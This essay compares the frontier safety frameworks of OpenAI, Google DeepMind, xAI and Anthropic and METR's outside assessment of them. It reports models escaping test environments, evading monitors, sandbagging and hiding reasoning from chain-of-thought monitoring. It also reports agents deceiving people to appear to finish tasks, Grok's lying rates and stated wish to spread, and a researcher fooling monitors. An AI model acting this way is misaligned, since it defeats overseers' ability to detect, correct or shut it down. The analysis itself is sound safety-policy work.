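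### What the law now asks for

OpenAI has two frameworks largely because of new laws. It published the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to show how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Companies may choose to sign the Act's Code of Practice, which describes one way to comply.

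The Code names four such risks: cyber attacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. SB 53 covers a narrower set, which includes a model evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers must therefore now publicly address some form of the scenarios that the press found striking in September 2025.

The Code may explain the headlines about shutdown. OpenAI defines loss of control as the inability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down" a model. Google's announcement of version 3.0 used the same three verbs, and both companies probably took them from the Code, which had appeared two months earlier. The sentence that prompted the coverage did not describe anything Google had seen a model do, and if the Code was the source, it was mostly regulatory vocabulary.

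OpenAI now has two definitions of severe harm. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, harm is severe if a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. If a frontier model caused a failure the size of CrowdStrike's, the harm would be severe under the first definition but far below the threshold of the second. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework reflects its own practices and the developing science of risk, while the newer Frontier Governance Framework is meant to meet legal requirements. Google's framework gives no figures for severe harm, so outsiders can't tell which definition it is closer to.

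The laws also brought manipulation back into OpenAI's rules, about a year after the company removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and sets no tier for the risk, so the laws led it to name manipulation without saying when it would act. It still thinks monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand.

Under all the frameworks, the developer decides which safeguards are adequate, but regulators may not leave that decision to the companies. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents escaped from test environments, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The state wants a court order requiring safeguards, which would give a judge a say in what counts as adequate.

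*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines what twelve of these frameworks commit companies to. The researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI developers' risk management. They scored each document on 65 weighted criteria, covering how the company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the process. As they point out, legislation increasingly treats these documents as a way to hold companies to account, so vague wording matters more than it did when the promises were voluntary.

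Governance is one of the vaguest parts of Google's framework. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind spends one paragraph on its governance structure, describing it as "well-established and comprehensive" without naming any committee. OpenAI is more specific. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. Outsiders who think a release was reckless therefore know who approved it, though this process doesn't guarantee that OpenAI's decisions are right.

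### Two ways to draw the line on loss of control

Google has argued for the safety of its models mainly on the grounds that they lack certain abilities, above all stealth. OpenAI also starts from abilities but splits them into three tiers.

A tier 1 model can reliably finish complex, multi-step tasks, though not as well as human experts, and deceives only in narrow situations where testers have pushed it to. A tier 2 model does complex, sustained work about as well as an expert and can reliably evade many kinds of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought. For example, it could plant a software flaw that survives expert review. A tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods. At this tier, no amount of monitoring the model's behavior or reasoning can reliably rule out that it is escaping control.

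OpenAI's tiers 2 and 3 both describe a model for which monitoring its reasoning is no longer enough. Google used to mark this point with its old level 2, which it has removed. OpenAI's tiers have limited practical effect, because OpenAI calls them exploratory except for AI self-improvement and does not tie a particular safeguard to each one.

The tiers also combine two abilities, engineering and concealment, that need not develop together. A model that is excellent at engineering but very poor at concealment would meet half of the tier 2 description, and so would a mediocre engineer that is very good at concealment. The second model is probably more dangerous for oversight. OpenAI would have to use its judgement to decide whether either belongs in tier 2.

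The companies handle uncertainty about a model's abilities in a similar way. Google includes "cannot rule out" in the definition of its stealth threshold. OpenAI's tier definitions don't include those words, but it applies a safety margin and says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not show that the model hadn't. It also treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use.

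### The same result under three sets of rules

Suppose testers tell a model to sabotage 100 coding tasks without alerting an AI monitor, and the model succeeds on 12. Suppose the model also understands its situation well.

Under version 3.1 of Google's framework, a model reaches the stealth threshold if it could get around "basic oversight mechanisms" well enough that Google cannot rule out a significant threat to human control. After 12 successes, the model would probably reach that threshold, because such a threat would be hard to rule out. Google would then have to judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model or putting it to high-risk use internally.

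OpenAI's tier 2 requires a model to evade detection reliably and by a variety of methods. A model that evaded one monitor in 12 of 100 attempts would stay below tier 2 because that rate is not reliable. Judging by its model card for Grok 4.20, xAI would report the 12 per cent rate and compare it with those of earlier models. If the previous model had succeeded 20 per cent of the time, the result would look like an improvement.

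These verdicts are compatible because they concern different questions. OpenAI's standard suits the danger of a long campaign, in which a model that is usually caught would not get far. Google's standard gives an earlier warning, but nearly every advanced model may soon exceed its threshold, and it will then no longer help distinguish the worrying models from the rest.

OpenAI's Astra model would probably have reached Google's stealth threshold, based on the results in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026. OpenAI reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. Astra could also "sometimes" evade OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. It had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely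 to include anything incriminating.

### When a model is able to misbehave

Once a developer knows that a model can evade its monitors, it can no longer argue that the model is safe solely because it lacks the ability to cause harm. OpenAI addresses this for Astra by arguing that the model is less inclined to misbehave than its predecessor. The company calls alignment its "primary lever" and monitoring an additional layer.

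OpenAI tested Astra in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks taken from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Because the sample is large and the work is realistic, this is much better evidence than a handful of invented dilemmas would be.

But the flags count only the misbehaviour that was noticed. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 per cent of the cases, giving 80 flags. Astra's 40 flags could then mean that it misbehaved 50 times and the monitor was as good as before, or that it misbehaved 80 times and the monitor caught only half. The second explanation is plausible for any monitor that relies on Astra's reasoning, since OpenAI found in the same card that Astra reveals less there. The truth may well lie between the two.

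Six days after publication, OpenAI revised the card to stress this sort of limit. The card now states that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings, and that readers should weigh the results alongside the model's awareness of being tested and the weaknesses of monitoring. OpenAI also clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training, which matters because a model can do well on a test simply by having been trained on something similar.

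OpenAI's more substantial reason for reassurance is that it found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It therefore thinks evasion may largely be limited to tasks that take little reasoning. Google relied on a similar condition for Gemini 3 Pro, and in both cases it is unclear how much harm a model can do with little reasoning.

### Loss of control as a set of rates

xAI goes furthest in treating loss of control as something to observe. Its card for Grok 4.20, dated 7 April 2026, has a chapter on the risk, but instead of asking whether the model could overpower its overseers, xAI reports how often it lies, flatters, overstates its confidence or acts against the people it works for.

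xAI measured lying by putting the model in situations that gave it a reason to lie, asking for its beliefs separately, and comparing the two answers. Grok 4.20 contradicted its own beliefs in 27 per cent of cases, down from 43 per cent for Grok 4. For other behaviours, an automated tool expanded human-written scenarios into detailed situations designed to put the model under pressure.

| Behaviour in the automated audit | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
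|---|---|---|---|
| Acted against the user | 23% | 22% | 14% |
| Acted against xAI | 12% | 12% | 4% |
| Helped with misuse when the operator's instructions encouraged it | 16% | 20% | 32% |
| Mentioned that it might be in a test | 10% | 8% | 9% |

The sabotage figures measure something very different from the hidden sabotage that Google worries about, so the apparent progress needs careful interpretation. In these scenarios, the model sees evidence that the operator is doing something terrible, such as deliberately flooding a village, and the audit records whether it acts against the operator without being asked. Many people would think better of a model that tried to save the village.

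This rate may drop mostly because the model has become more obedient, and the third row of the table fits that explanation. xAI attributes the rise in misuse to Grok's better grasp of the operator's instructions. An obedient model is easier to control, but whoever writes its instructions can also do more harm with it. Google's framework treats misuse and misalignment separately, which could make it easy to miss that a fix for one can make the other worse.

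By measuring behaviour, a developer can detect a change for the worse long before a model is dangerous, without having to guess how much stealth a catastrophe would take. These measurements also cover flattery, which fits none of Google's thresholds well.

But an average over invented scenarios may be a poor guide to the rare situation in which a capable model does something disastrous. A model may also act differently when it suspects it is being tested, and xAI accepts that a model that rarely mentions tests may still suspect them.

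A further doubt comes from xAI's use of an AI judge to penalise undesirable behaviour during training, partly in settings built to provoke it. If those settings resemble the later tests, the model may learn to pass the tests without changing much elsewhere. The sycophancy results are weak evidence of this. When a user suggested a wrong answer, Grok 4.20 changed its own answer 4 per cent of the time, down from 7 per cent. On a second measure, which compares its replies to users with opposite beliefs, it hardly improved, going from 36 to 35 per cent.

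xAI also asked Grok what it would do if it had no duties or constraints. The model expressed desires to modify itself, increase its own intelligence, spread and explore the universe. This could easily be an echo of science fiction in the training data, and I would put little weight on it. It was candid of xAI to print it.

Anthropic also studies behaviour, but tends to examine particular cases in more depth. After the 2026 break-ins, it replayed individual runs with altered evidence to find out why Claude had gone ahead, which reveals more about a model's motives than a rate does. Its earlier *Sabotage Risk Report* put the risk from its 2025 models at very low but not negligible. METR reviewed that report with unusual access. Anthropic gave it the unredacted text, an unredacted draft of a critical review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, written answers to questions, and interviews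 with key employees. Showing internal criticism to an outside reviewer is good practice, because that is where the weak points of a company's argument are most likely to be written down.

xAI's method for testing manipulation is much less thorough than Google's. Grok 4.20 had 15 turns of conversation to get a version of Grok 3 Mini that does not reason before it answers to say a secret codeword. It had to do this without using the word itself and without the other model guessing it. Grok 4.20 won 8 per cent of games, down from 13 per cent for Grok 4, and xAI concluded that the model's persuasiveness posed no significant risk.

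The inference that a model cannot be a master manipulator because it fails a simple codeword game against a small model assumes the game is an easier version of persuading a person, which is not obvious. In Google's studies, chatbots influenced people's savings decisions with what seems to have been mostly ordinary argument, and a model could be good at that and poor at the codeword game.

### Who has declared a threshold reached

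OpenAI has gone furthest, confirming in GPT-6 Astra's system card that the model meets the Critical threshold for cyber attacks, the higher of OpenAI's two levels. Before the launch, OpenAI had announced that it could not rule out that level. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been at High, the lower level.

Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. This definition is much more concrete than Google's cyber CCL, which depends on whether a model's help adds expected harm on a severe scale. A tester can check whether a model found the flaws, but checking Google's threshold also requires estimating how many attackers would use the model and how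 much damage they would do.

By November, OpenAI had also declared that one of its models had reached a threshold for AI research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is at High for self-improvement, while its companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, is below that level. Both are at Critical for cyber attacks and High for biological and chemical weapons.

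As of July 2026, Google had found no model that reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL), and in October it still saw no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Anthropic, by contrast, could not clearly rule out the relevant weapons risk for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and has said it may be about to reach its threshold for AI research. xAI makes no such declaration for Grok 4.20 and concludes that, with safeguards, the model poses no significantly greater risk than earlier generations.

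On AI research, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on tests for the High level, so the company can rate a model on launch day. Google can confirm its acceleration level only in hindsight. Two equally capable models could easily get different verdicts in the same week, so these verdicts are a poor basis for ranking the companies' models or their honesty.

The weapons thresholds differ in whom they cover. OpenAI's second tier for weapons covers novices with a basic technical background, and OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. Google's CCL covers people with low to medium resources, whatever their training. A skilled virologist with no money falls under Google's CCL but not under OpenAI's second tier. OpenAI covers experts in the tier above, which concerns new and highly dangerous agents. The baselines are closer, since both are meant to exclude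 the help that people now get from generative AI.

xAI's verdict on cyber attacks follows a different logic again. Grok 4.20 solved 53 per cent of a public set of hacking challenges without guidance, up from 43 per cent for Grok 4. xAI reasons that this does not exceed what other leading models can do, and so does not substantially increase the risk. By that reasoning, a developer that matched GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability a month after its release could say the same, although OpenAI would call the model Critical.

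Google considers rivals only after it has decided whether a model has reached the threshold. This order is better because the public at least learns that the model is dangerous, even if Google then argues that releasing it changes little.

xAI's card also contains a small slip that shows why outsiders should be able to see the numbers. The text says that Grok 4.20 did worse than the human baseline on questions about genetic cloning. The card's own figures have the model at 67 per cent and the humans at 60. The slip makes the model sound less capable in an area that matters for biological weapons, and a reader who had only the summary would not have known.

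### What a verdict obliges a developer to do

The largest practical difference between Google and OpenAI is in what they require before release. At its High level, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk before it deploys a model. At its Critical level, it must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model and restricted access to them. It required the model to pass alignment tests before employees could use it, limited that use at first, and monitored everything the model did with tools. The monitoring system pages staff who can stop the work. Work that did not meet these rules had to pause until it did.

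Google's framework would require less for a model equally capable at hacking. Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind must secure the weights of a model at the cyber CCL, but it has to review deployment safeguards only before external release, because the framework treats hacking as misuse.

Google's cyber rules cover misuse but not misalignment, which made sense when the only worry was a criminal using the model. In the 2026 break-ins, no criminal was involved, and the models were just trying to finish an exercise. OpenAI says its new protections cover harmful hacking due to either misuse or misalignment. Under Google's framework, a Gemini model would face an internal review only if it had also reached the threshold for stealth or for AI research. Google says it may do more in practice than the framework requires, and it presumably does after its own incident, but it would be better to make this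 a rule.

OpenAI has since extended its reviews to a model's whole life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides that life into the stages of research, internal use and external release. According to EconoTimes, a model and its safeguards must pass a review before moving from one stage to the next.

During research, OpenAI trains models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to break out of the test environments. If a model reaches the internet anyway, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work. Before employees can use the model more widely, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors can spot unsafe actions. In the last stage, OpenAI runs more safety tests and reviews the alerts from internal use.

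OpenAI has already paused work and delayed models because of these rules, which makes them more credible than rules that have never delayed a product. It stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. It also held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

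One of the new controls can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and it stops the most capable research models automatically if the control system fails. The automatic stop may be more valuable, because a model cannot then avoid being shut down by disabling the control system. An agent can do some damage in 35 seconds, but people can take far longer to notice a problem and give the order, as the 2026 break-ins showed.

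OpenAI wants to go further. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a full safety case. For now, OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that the arguments in a safety case can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

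Google adopted safety cases earlier than OpenAI but asks for them only before release or high-risk internal use, while OpenAI asks for them during development. Google's timing is sensible if the main danger comes from outsiders, but OpenAI's is better if a model can do harm while its developer is still training and testing it, as several did in 2026. OpenAI's arguments are so far less complete, however.

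### METR's view from inside four companies

Each company so far has assessed its own models. METR's assessment of February and March 2026 is the main outside attempt to compare them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, including how they use AI agents in their own work. The assessment did not include xAI.

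METR asked whether those agents could begin a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run by themselves without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down.

The first part of the finding sounds alarming and the second reassuring, but both depend on how hard the company looks for rogue deployments. A few agents running unnoticed on spare computers would count as one even if they did little, and they would last until someone had a reason to investigate.

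METR judged the agents' ability using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges such as hacking METR's own infrastructure, and what the companies told it about their internal use of agents. The agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided the results were easy to check. In one benchmark, they recreated complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do.

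This supports Google's claim that its models of that period were not stealthy enough to cause severe harm. It also shows how narrow the claim is, since agents without much stealth could plausibly still start a rogue deployment.

METR drew its evidence on motive mostly from real incidents, which it collected from public reports, the companies' private disclosures and cheating in its own tests. It rated each incident on how far the agent exceeded its permitted limits and how much it tried to hide. METR put little weight on invented scenarios designed to reveal a model's tendencies, an approach nearly the opposite of xAI's.

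On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. METR therefore presumably has in mind a more ordinary motive, such as finishing a task. For example, an agent might start extra copies of itself without telling anyone because the job needs more computing power. The break-ins a few months later are consistent with such a motive.

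METR's confidence that a company would catch a serious attempt rests largely on monitoring. METR had technical information showing that the companies' best models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. The companies also said they had not deliberately trained that reasoning to look legible.

In a practical test, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors with access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming, like the access they have to a model's reasoning, would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do what the researcher did.

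The experiment shows how much of the protection comes from being able to read the plan, and this part of the assessment has become outdated fastest. Six months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to write down anything incriminating and could sometimes evade its monitors when told to. METR had expected something like this, warning that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months. Its finding that agents could not sustain a rogue deployment therefore applies to the models of early 2026 and may not hold for those of December.

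METR tested the monitors from inside at only one of the four companies, and it had to rely on the companies for some key facts, such as how the models were trained. Its summary gives one conclusion for all four, with no separate verdict on Google. METR calls the assessment the most rigorous to date in a progress report partly addressed to its donors, so it had a reason to present its work favorably, although I know of no more rigorous assessment.

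METR argues that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is more promising for misalignment than assessing one model at its release. The events of 2026 support this, because a model can do harm inside a company for months before it has a release date. Google's framework still ties its full assessment to the first external release, and requires periodic assessments of misalignment risk only for models at the stealth threshold.

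OpenAI has begun to involve outside assessors more regularly. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announces that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce will examine the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models from a secure environment on the company's premises. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, settling disputes and when the assessors may publish. In version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind promises to involve outside parties "where required or appropriate", and Google decides when that is.
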